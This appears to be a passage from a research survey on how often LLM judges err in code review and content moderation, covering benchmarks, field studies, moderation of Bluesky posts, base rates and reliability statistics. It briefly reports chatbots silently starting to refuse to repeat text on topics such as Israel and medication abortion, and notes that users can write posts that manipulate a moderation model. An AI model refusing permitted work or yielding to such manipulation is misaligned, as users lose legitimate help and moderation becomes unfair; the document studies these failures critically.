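The kind of fault in a benchmark also affects how often judges miss it. For each of 42 designs, Mahmud tested twelve judges on a real LLM mistake and on an artificial fault made by changing a single operator. The judges missed the real mistake in 28 of 504 judgments and the artificial fault in 9 of 504. A swapped operator is probably easier to spot than a mistake in LLM-written code that looks right. Benchmarks with planted faults may therefore understate how often judges accept faulty code.

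### From short functions to large changes

In a benchmark of short functions, the prompt contains almost everything the judge needs, because the requirement describes the whole task and the function works on its own. A change to a large program, however, may fail because of how it interacts with code in another file, and the report that prompted the change may not fully specify the desired behaviour. Reviewers also tend to see changes that have already passed some tests, so the faults that are easiest to find have already been fixed.

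Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used this harder kind of material. They collected 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a large web framework, in response to real bug reports and feature requests. All 90 passed the original benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The judges could search the repository and write and run their own tests. These are the results at the high-effort setting:

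| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

At low effort, the judges accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong patches.

Judges now err mostly by accepting faulty code rather than rejecting correct code. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of Mahmud's faulty hardware modules but half of the wrong Django patches. A team that had seen only the results for short functions would expect a strict judge that accepts almost no faulty code.

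About one in six Django patches that pass the original benchmark fails the stronger tests. At that rate, 100 patches would include about 17 wrong ones. Opus at high effort would reject about 9 of these and accept the other 8, but it would also reject about 5 correct patches. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%.

The true miss rate may be lower, because the stronger tests sometimes check behaviour that the bug report never asked for. Shen and colleagues used an LLM to examine this for the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of them and did not require it for 32, while most of the others were unclear. A judge that accepted one of those 32 patches may have been right, given the only instructions it had. The problem resembles Farrag's faulty labels, except that it makes judges look too lenient rather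 than too strict.

Opus's familiarity with Django may also have affected the results. Opus could reproduce all the new lines of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues from the report alone. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where it seemed to rely on its memory of the fix, compared with 46% in other reviews. This doesn't prove that memory caused the mistakes, because patches for well-known issues may have been harder to judge.

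### Finding a defect without a hint

Shen and colleagues told the judge what each patch was meant to achieve and asked whether it did. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) set a more open task in *CR-Bench-v2*. They took 174 known defects in Python projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI reviewers comment on that pull request. A reviewer succeeded if at least one comment identified the known defect.

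The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Both models criticised and revised their own reviews before finishing. The GPT-5.2 system found 46% of the severe defects and 27% of the medium ones. Models from late 2026 might find more.

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial code review tool, found 8% of the defects, although LLM judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A tool can apparently make many sensible suggestions and still miss faults that later cause trouble. The usefulness rating is also uncertain, because the three LLMs that gave the ratings disagreed about how many comments were useful.

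The projects had merged all of these defects, so the collection leaves out any that human reviewers caught at the time. The test is hard, and neither Pereira and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues gave the same changes to human reviewers for comparison.

Missing context explains some of the failures. The first version of the *CR-Bench* benchmark (2026) links some missed defects to information outside the changed lines, such as how other components behave. OpenAI has a code reviewer that checks all of its internal pull requests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that reviewing with access to the whole repository worked significantly better than reviewing the changed lines alone.

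### What developers do with the comments

Field studies assess review comments by counting how developers respond, because no test suite can show whether a comment was worth making. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Of 31,073 comments with a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

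In 43% of the rejections, or about 24% of all comments with a reply, the developer answered that the problem didn't exist. In a further 24% of the rejections, the developer had made a deliberate compromise. For example, CodeRabbit flagged missing error handling in a function, and the developer replied that the prototype didn't need any. The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month.

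These figures cover only the 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that developers replied to, so they don't give its overall error rate. Developers may fix the code without replying when they agree with a comment, or ignore a comment they find useless. Another limitation is that an LLM sorted most of the replies, though its sorting agreed well with the researchers' on a sample.

Other studies count how many comment threads developers mark as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments on Python projects and found that developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's as resolved.

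Resolution rates undercount accepted suggestions. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the suggestion but never marked the thread as resolved. In 112, the flagged code was intentional, and in 67, the suggestion was wrong.

A problem can also remain in the code after its review thread is resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative numbers but accepts −3. The developer reformats the line, and the review site marks the comment as outdated although the function behaves as before. A later change rejects −3 but still accepts zero. In simulated histories of this kind, treating outdated comments as resolved wrongly counted the problem as solved in 73% of the states where it remained. The simulation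 does not show how often this happens in real projects.

Results from different companies are hard to compare. Alenezi cites a resolution rate of 73.8% at the manufacturer Beko, while *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites about 40% for a Google tool that checks code against written guidelines. At OpenAI, over 80% of developers' reactions to its reviewer were positive, according to Trębacz.

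Anthropic's figure of under 1% incorrect findings isn't directly comparable with CodeRabbit's 24%, because Anthropic's covers all findings and CodeRabbit's covers only comments that drew a reply. Anthropic's reviewer also reported findings more often on larger changes, with at least one on 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50.

### Effects on human reviewers

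There is little evidence that these tools save people work. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after a company introduced a review bot, though the drop could be due to chance. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers agreed that the tool had saved them time.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers mostly preferred a tool that offered a full review at the start over one that answered questions on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

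Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared coding agents' pull requests that only people had reviewed with those that only AI tools had reviewed. Projects merged 68.4% of the human-reviewed pull requests and 45.2% of the AI-reviewed ones. This difference doesn't show that AI review led to worse outcomes, because people may have chosen to review the more promising changes, and a change that no person looks at is likely to be abandoned whatever the tool writes about it.

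Trębacz also warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much. If people read a change less carefully once the reviewer has found nothing, the defects it misses will do more harm, and counting accepted comments won't reveal them.

Some companies let an LLM's verdict replace human review for certain code changes. At Meta, an LLM sorts the possible risks in a change and decides whether it is safe enough to merge. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the system approves a change only if the model states a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Without a human reviewer, a false acceptance puts faulty code into the product, while a false rejection delays the developer.

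## Errors in content moderation

Errors are harder to count in content moderation than in code review, because developers can settle most arguments about a function by running it, while no test can show whether a comment is a personal attack. Sometimes it is unclear whether a moderation verdict was an error.

Platforms have nevertheless started to rely on these judges. In March 2026, Meta was testing LLM-based moderation tools and planned to use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI did about half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), though that half may include work done by older classifiers as well as LLMs.

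### One decision, from post to appeal

Take again the forum that bans personal attacks and the comment "Third time you've posted this. Do you read anything before you type?"

The software first puts the comment and the forum's written policy into a prompt. Policies can be long, and in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words for the social network Bluesky and 26,000 for Meta. These policies name the violations, explain the principles behind them, and give detailed rules with exceptions.

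The prompt may also include context. For example, the thread might show that the other user did post the same link three times, which makes the comment look more like a fair complaint. The software can also retrieve precedents, which are similar past comments and the decisions on them.

The judge returns a verdict on the comment and often the rule it applied. It may correctly find that the comment breaks a rule but cite the wrong one, which matters to an author who wants to contest the decision. The software then leaves the comment up, removes it, or passes it to a human moderator, depending on the verdict and the judge's confidence.

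If the platform removes a comment, the person who posted it can usually appeal. At Meta, people still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Appeals reveal comments that were wrongly removed, but not rule-breaking comments that were left up, because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

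Some moderation decisions may have no single right answer. A rule against attacks can conflict with an exception for criticism, and a debating forum may tolerate a tone that a support group wouldn't. Even experienced moderators disagree on such cases. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, examines how much harder these cases are for models.

### Applying Bluesky's policy

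Majumdar and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models that read both text and images could apply Bluesky's policy. They collected four sets of 1,000 posts from 2025:

| Set of posts | Share that people judged violating |
|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% |
| Unlabelled posts very similar to labelled ones | 34.6% |
| Posts from verified organisations | 0% |

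Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). None of the labellers was a professional moderator.

These are the results on the random posts when the judges had the full written policy. Recall ($R$) is the share of violating posts that a judge flags, and precision ($P$) is the share of the posts it flags that do violate the policy. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$.

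| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 62% | 44% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, which combines automated labels with human moderators, but almost half of Gemini's flags were wrong. Bluesky's system missed most violations but made no false rejections in this sample, so a platform that cares most about not silencing people might prefer it despite its lower F1. The sample contains only about 25 violating posts, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points.

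The judges flagged the most posts when the prompt gave only the names and short definitions of the violations. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules came from Hive, the outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

The researchers also tried teaching the models by example, with ten past decisions for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. Typical examples of each violation worked best. Gemini's F1 was almost the same as with written instructions (0.59). Gemma's recall rose from 67% to 92%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%, so it had mostly become more likely to flag posts. The examples also slowed Gemma from about 49 posts a minute to about 10, and made GPT-5.6 32 times as expensive to run.

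Showing the judges the labelled posts most similar to the one under review made them flag far too many posts, especially as "rude". A likely reason is that the close matches were all violations, while the safe examples came from organisations and looked quite different, so a harmless joke would appear next to ten offensive ones.

Models trained specifically for AI safety did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4, which is built to spot unsafe chatbot conversations, flagged 15% of the harmless posts from verified organisations under its own rules and 4% under Bluesky's. The general model it derives from flagged 2%.

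### Where two judges read the policy differently

Gemma and Qwen usually gave a post the same label. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1 (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled and higher on the other three sets.

Majumdar and colleagues then asked both judges to cite the parts of the policy that supported each decision. The policy has 177 rules, and each judge cited only about half of them. The two judges cited the rules with similar frequency when they gave the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82), but less so when their labels differed (0.58).

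Gemma often called a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen called the same post safe, citing an exception. For an obscene insult aimed at both Christ and the reader, Gemma chose "intolerance" because of the religious target and Qwen chose "rude" because of the language. The rule a judge cites may not be what produced its verdict, but in these cases the policy supports both readings.

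Two of the researchers independently chose the better decision in each disagreement between the judges. Their kappa was only 0.27. When one judge called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision in 40% of cases. The original labels had a higher kappa of 0.81, which makes sense because most posts in the benchmark are easy and the judges disagreed mainly on the hard ones. An accuracy figure for those hard posts would depend heavily on who labeled them.

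### When violations are rare

Gemini had a low false rejection rate despite its precision of 55%. With 2.7% of posts violating, that precision and a recall of 67% imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the allowed posts. Its precision was still low because allowed posts far outnumbered violating ones.

If the error rates stay the same and only the share of violating posts changes, a million posts would give these results:

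| Share violating | Violations caught | Allowed posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 201,000 | 10,500 | 95% |
| 2.7% | 18,090 | 14,595 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 3,350 | 14,925 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 670 | 14,985 | 4% |

With $\pi$ as the share of violating posts, $R$ as recall and $f$ as the false rejection rate, the last column is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 0.1% of posts break the rules, a judge with Gemini's false rejection rate would be right on only 6% of its flags, even if it caught every violation. To be right on half of them with a recall of 67%, it would need a false rejection rate of about 0.07%, less than a twentieth of Gemini's. A share of 0.1% is realistic for a single kind of violation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%.

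A platform can avoid part of this problem by sending the judge only posts that users have reported or a low-compute classifier has flagged, since violations are more common among those posts. However, violations that this first step misses never reach the judge.

### What past decisions add

In their October 2026 benchmark, Mazzoni and Failla tested two typed decision models, Jev and the open-source Laya, on five datasets. PluRule contains Reddit comments with each community's rules, and HateModerate contains sentences with Facebook's hate-speech policy. For the other three, the task is only to decide whether a post is offensive or unsafe. OLID contains tweets, HateXplain contains social-media posts, and the last dataset is a text version of the Bluesky posts, with images replaced by another model's descriptions.

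The researchers gave the models the five most similar past cases and the decision on each. This can improve a judge's ability to tell violating posts from allowed ones, or merely change how often it flags. AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance, separates the two because it depends only on how the scores rank the posts, not on the cut-off for flagging. For yes-or-no questions, the results were:

| Dataset and judge | AUROC, no cases | AUROC, with cases | Accuracy, no cases | Accuracy, with cases |
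|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, Jev | 0.789 | 0.816 | 69.7% | 74.0% |
| OLID, Laya | 0.800 | 0.702 | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| HateXplain, Jev | 0.749 | 0.755 | 56.3% | 63.3% |
| HateXplain, Laya | 0.604 | 0.515 | 56.1% | 43.3% |
| Bluesky, Jev | 0.902 | 0.940 | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| Bluesky, Laya | 0.658 | 0.723 | 62.2% | 50.5% |

Past cases helped Jev distinguish unsafe content from safe content on all three datasets, but only slightly on HateXplain. Its 7-point gain in accuracy there must come mostly from a better threshold for flagging content. Past cases also helped Laya distinguish unsafe Bluesky posts from safe ones, but its accuracy fell by 12 points. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged about 77% of the posts when given past cases and 41% when not, although only 30% were unsafe.

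The gains on the Bluesky posts may be larger than a platform would see. The past cases came from the same benchmark, which includes nearly a thousand posts from verified organisations, all of them safe. If the five cases retrieved for a news organisation's post all come from this group, the model can infer the correct label from theirs.

On PluRule, Jev also had to name the broken rule. In the six largest communities, adding past cases to the full list of rules raised the share of violating comments for which Jev named the right rule from 37% to 62%. Jev still cleared 68% of the allowed comments, so the gain reflects a better ability to tell violating comments from allowed ones. On the benchmark's official test set, which covers many more communities, the gain was smaller, from 35% to 44%.

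Jev's overall accuracy on that test set was highest when it was given past cases but no written rules (58.3%, compared with 53.6% when given both), but in that setup it named the right rule for only 27% of violating comments, while clearing 90% of allowed ones. Half of the comments are allowed, so a judge that always answered "No rules broken" would score 50%. Jev gave that answer more often without the written rules, partly because it could choose only among rules that the retrieved cases had broken.

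In the same table, context helped GPT-5.2 only slightly. It chose correctly on 55.0% of PluRule comments when it saw only the comment and on 57.7% with the most helpful version of the full context. Picking the best of several versions may exaggerate the gain. Majumdar and colleagues showed their judges single posts without the surrounding conversation, which they consider a particular weakness for the label "rude".

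### Choosing what a person should review

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful if its confidence shows which verdicts to check. Mazzoni and Failla measured how many verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.8 and how often those were right:

| Dataset and judge | All verdicts right | Share with high confidence | High-confidence verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
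| OLID, Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain, Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| PluRule test set, Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| HateModerate, Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Bluesky, Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

Jev's confidence was useful on every dataset. On the Bluesky posts, people who reviewed only its less confident verdicts (28% of the total) would see about 69% of all the errors. On the PluRule test set, however, they would have to review 59% of the comments, and a third of the unreviewed verdicts would still be wrong. Laya's confidence was no help on the Bluesky posts, since its confident verdicts were slightly less accurate than the rest.

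*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a similar spread among older open models on its benchmark of about 1,400 items. If people reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the other half would be 4%, compared with 14% on all items, while OLMo-2-7B's would still be 25%.

A platform can use a model's low confidence to find verdicts that may be wrong. It might also want people to review posts on which humans would disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tries to predict these posts by having five LLM agents judge each one and comparing their reasoning.

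A human reviewer may also follow a wrong suggestion. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. Some saw one AI suggestion with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several options. When the AI was wrong, those who saw the arguments chose more accurately than those who saw one suggestion. The participants were acting as ordinary users, so trained moderators may be harder to mislead.

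### Opposite errors on the same posts

Gemma and Qwen agreed on most Bluesky posts, but other pairs of models differ far more. Hu gave every model the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful:

| Judge | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |

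Hu compares judges by their expected cost per item:

$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi)\,f + \pi \lambda m$$

Here $f$ is the false rejection rate, $m$ is the share of harmful items missed, and $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false rejection. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the expected loss is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, so OLMo is the better choice even though it misses half of the harmful items. If a miss is ten times as bad, the expected loss is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen, so Qwen is the better choice.

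A judge that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of 0.05 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. When errors are weighted equally and harmful posts are rare, neither model is worth using on every post.

A model's verdicts can also change with the persona it is told to adopt. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested models with different political personas. On one of its datasets, agreement between Llama 3.1 70B's personas averaged a kappa of 0.56 when their politics were similar and 0.39 when they were different. On a larger dataset the gap was smaller, at 0.77 compared with 0.70.

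### Changes in the policy's wording

Hu reworded the instructions for four models on three of the benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model still leaned the same way, towards either false rejections or misses. Replacing the letter labels with "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the lean in four of the 12, all with Gemma 2 or OLMo. The labels therefore mattered more than the wording of the instructions in this small test.

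Larger changes to the policy have more effect. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags from the Bluesky judges, even though the judges kept 95% to 96% of their verdicts across the four versions of the written policy. This is possible because the judges flag few ordinary posts. If the share of flagged posts falls from 8% to 4%, up to 96% of the verdicts can stay the same.

Even a policy's name can affect a model's accuracy. When Mazzoni and Failla showed Jev past cases from HateModerate with arbitrary codes in place of the policies' names, it judged whether a sentence broke any rule with 83% accuracy, compared with 78% when they used the real names. The real names may have suggested broader rules than Facebook's actual ones.

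*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt can't provide stable moderation by itself, partly because users can write posts that manipulate the model. *Case as Judge* (2026) replaces the LLM's final decision with a vote among the labels of similar past cases. Moderators put a policy change into effect by relabelling the stored cases, so rewording the policy alone changes nothing. However, any inconsistency in the old decisions carries over to new ones.

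Earlier posts judged in the same conversation can change verdicts as well, as in Temkit's experiment with forum comments.

### Slurs, identity terms and languages

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group with affection or pride. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether eight LLM systems could tell such reclaimed uses from insults. They used 300 posts from the dataset behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), 100 for each of three slurs, one each against Black people, gay people and women. At least five people from the targeted community had labelled each post.

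The systems' kappa with the majority of these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt defined both kinds of use.

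Most of these models are from 2024, and the test put some of them at a disadvantage. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to check requests to chatbots. The annotators also answered assuming that the post's author belonged to the group, which a short post often doesn't reveal. Without that information, a judge could reasonably classify some of the same words as insults.

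In one system, ShieldGemma, adding an exception for reclaimed language to the policy lowered the average predicted probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for insults. This corrected many false rejections, but much of the effect was equivalent to raising the threshold for a violation, which would also let more real insults through.

Identity terms can mislead a judge even when a post contains no slur. In Hu's benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a post whose author wrote that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B allowed a statement that disabled children should not attend public schools, which is hostile but contains no offensive word.

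Earlier hate-speech classifiers also treated features of African American English as signs of toxicity, according to research that Chance and Chang review. Less evidence exists on whether the language models used as judges in late 2026 do the same. Hu's items are all in English and aren't broken down by dialect, and Majumdar and colleagues didn't test for bias between groups. None of these studies reports error rates by language.

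Meta claims that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. But in November 2026, employees told *The Guardian* that the systems often misunderstand nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that break no rule (summarised in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Neither Meta's claim nor the employees' account includes an error rate.

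### Drift

Switching to a new version of a model can change a platform's moderation even if its policy stays the same. To look for such changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues sent several systems the same texts, taken from Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, every two weeks (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). GPT-4.1 refused to repeat text about Israel substantially more often in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had not announced either change.

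Most of these tests measured whether a chatbot would repeat a text, not how it would judge whether a user's post breaks a rule. Only OpenAI's moderation service returned verdicts. Nobody seems to have published a similar record of LLM judges' verdicts on ordinary posts across model updates. Such a record would probably be useful, since acceptance rates changed greatly between two versions of Claude Opus in Guo's study of paper reviews.

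Bugs can also cause sudden changes in live systems. One briefly more than doubled Meta's false rejections in late 2025, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Changes in how people label samples can affect measurements too. In the same period, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better training for the reviewers who label the samples.

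### Error rates in live use

Meta reports that the precision of its enforcement, meaning the share of actions that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the content the company has acted on. Sometimes two people review the same item, with a third to break ties.

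Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. The two figures are consistent because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of content removed for any violation at under 1%, and 9% of 1% is 0.09%. There are hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistakes for every hundred billion.

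The precision figure covers LLMs, older classifiers and human moderators together, and leaves out missed violations. Prevalence gives some idea of how much violating content remains, but it isn't a false acceptance rate. Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence, so future figures will need correcting for the AI's errors.

Meta's comparisons of AI with people give only relative changes. In an early test on sexual solicitation, the AI found more than twice as many violations as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. In November 2026, Meta reported that its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Without the underlying rates, outsiders cannot calculate how many posts the systems get wrong. The average could also improve while moderation in some languages gets worse.

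According to the European Commission, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The requirement applies to automated systems in general, so a platform can comply without publishing a separate figure for LLM judges.

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed internally, according to the European Commission. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent out-of-court dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they resolved. Both figures include decisions made by people, and both are probably well above the overall error rate because users have more reason to appeal when a decision looks wrong.

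None of these publications gives a false acceptance rate for LLM judges in live use, and none breaks down false acceptance or false rejection rates by language, dialect or model version.

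## Measuring a judge's reliability and correcting its results

Suppose 5% of a forum's posts break its rules and a judge approves everything. Its verdicts agree with the correct labels on 95% of posts, although it never finds a violation. Kappa exposes such a judge by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the judge assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. This judge outputs "allowed" every time, and 95% of the labels are "allowed", so $p_e = 1 \times 0.95 + 0 \times 0.05 = 0.95$. Since $p_o$ is also 0.95, kappa is 0.

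Kappa also depends on how common bad items are. The invented code reviewer from the beginning rejects 10% of correct functions and accepts 20% of faulty ones. Its kappa is 0.65 if 200 of 1,000 functions are faulty, but 0.21 if only 20 are. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to see both error rates next to them.

If every item has the same correct label, kappa is 0 for any judge. This can happen with RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, because its usual software always shows the preferred answer first. The correct label is then always "A", and $p_o$ and $p_e$ both equal the share of "A" verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* avoided the problem by randomising the order of the answers.

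### Consistent judges that are often wrong

A judge is valid to the extent that its verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. The clearest test of validity is JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. These are the results for five of the judges:

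| Judge | Agreement between repeat runs (alpha) | Changed after a swap | Kappa with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.72 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.72 |

Qwen3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally consistent, but Qwen's verdicts were only weakly related to which answer was correct. MiniMax-M2.7 was much less consistent than Qwen but far more often right. The researchers turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, so the same judges might do better in normal use.

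On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the three outcomes (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner in those comparisons.

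A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. The MT-Bench kappas are so close that a tiny difference can move a judge several places, and predicting preferences is also a different task from spotting errors. The researchers recommend testing a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind, in both orders, and with at least three runs. The repeat runs also provide the figure needed to calculate the excess.

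### Closer marks without a better ranking

Judges that give scores can come close to human scores without separating good work from bad. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five LLMs mark 55 scripts from a physics course at Durham University. Each script contained five short essays, and five people had also marked it out of 100. The table compares the average mark of the five LLMs with the average human mark:

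| What the LLMs received besides the script | Average error (marks) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Marking guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and five example scripts with their marks | 3.2 | 0.03 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the scripts in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

The example scripts showed the LLMs where marks usually fall, raising their average mark from 52 to 64, compared with a human average of 66. With the examples, the LLMs' marks were also more tightly bunched than the human ones. Giving every script 66 without reading it would probably have worked as well, since the spread of the human marks implies that this would be off by only two or three marks on average.

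The human markers barely agreed with each other either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. The LLMs had hardly any agreed order to match, so the low correlations don't prove that they misjudged the essays, but the small error is no evidence that they marked well.

The opposite happened with 1,151 school and textbook questions that an older LLM had answered. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges a deliberately wrong model solution, the average error rose from 13% of the available marks to 32%, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. The judges marked far too harshly but could still mostly tell better answers from worse ones. A judge like that could help to pick the best answers, but not to decide who passes.

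### Estimating the true rate

Sometimes a platform only needs to know how many posts break the rules, not which verdicts are wrong. It can estimate that number from the judge's verdicts if people label a sample of the posts.

The sample gives two rates. Sensitivity ($Se$, the same as recall) is the share of violating posts that the judge flags, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of allowed posts that it clears. If a share $\theta$ of all posts violates the rules, the judge flags a share

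$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 14% of posts, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected estimate of the violation rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10.6%. To check this, suppose 106 of 1,000 posts are violations. The judge would flag about 95 of them and about 45 of the 894 allowed posts, for a total of 140, or 14%.

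The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen introduced it for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and work out how uncertain the result is. With $J = Se + Sp - 1$, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right)$$

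for $n$ posts judged, $m_0$ allowed posts labelled and $m_1$ violating posts labelled.

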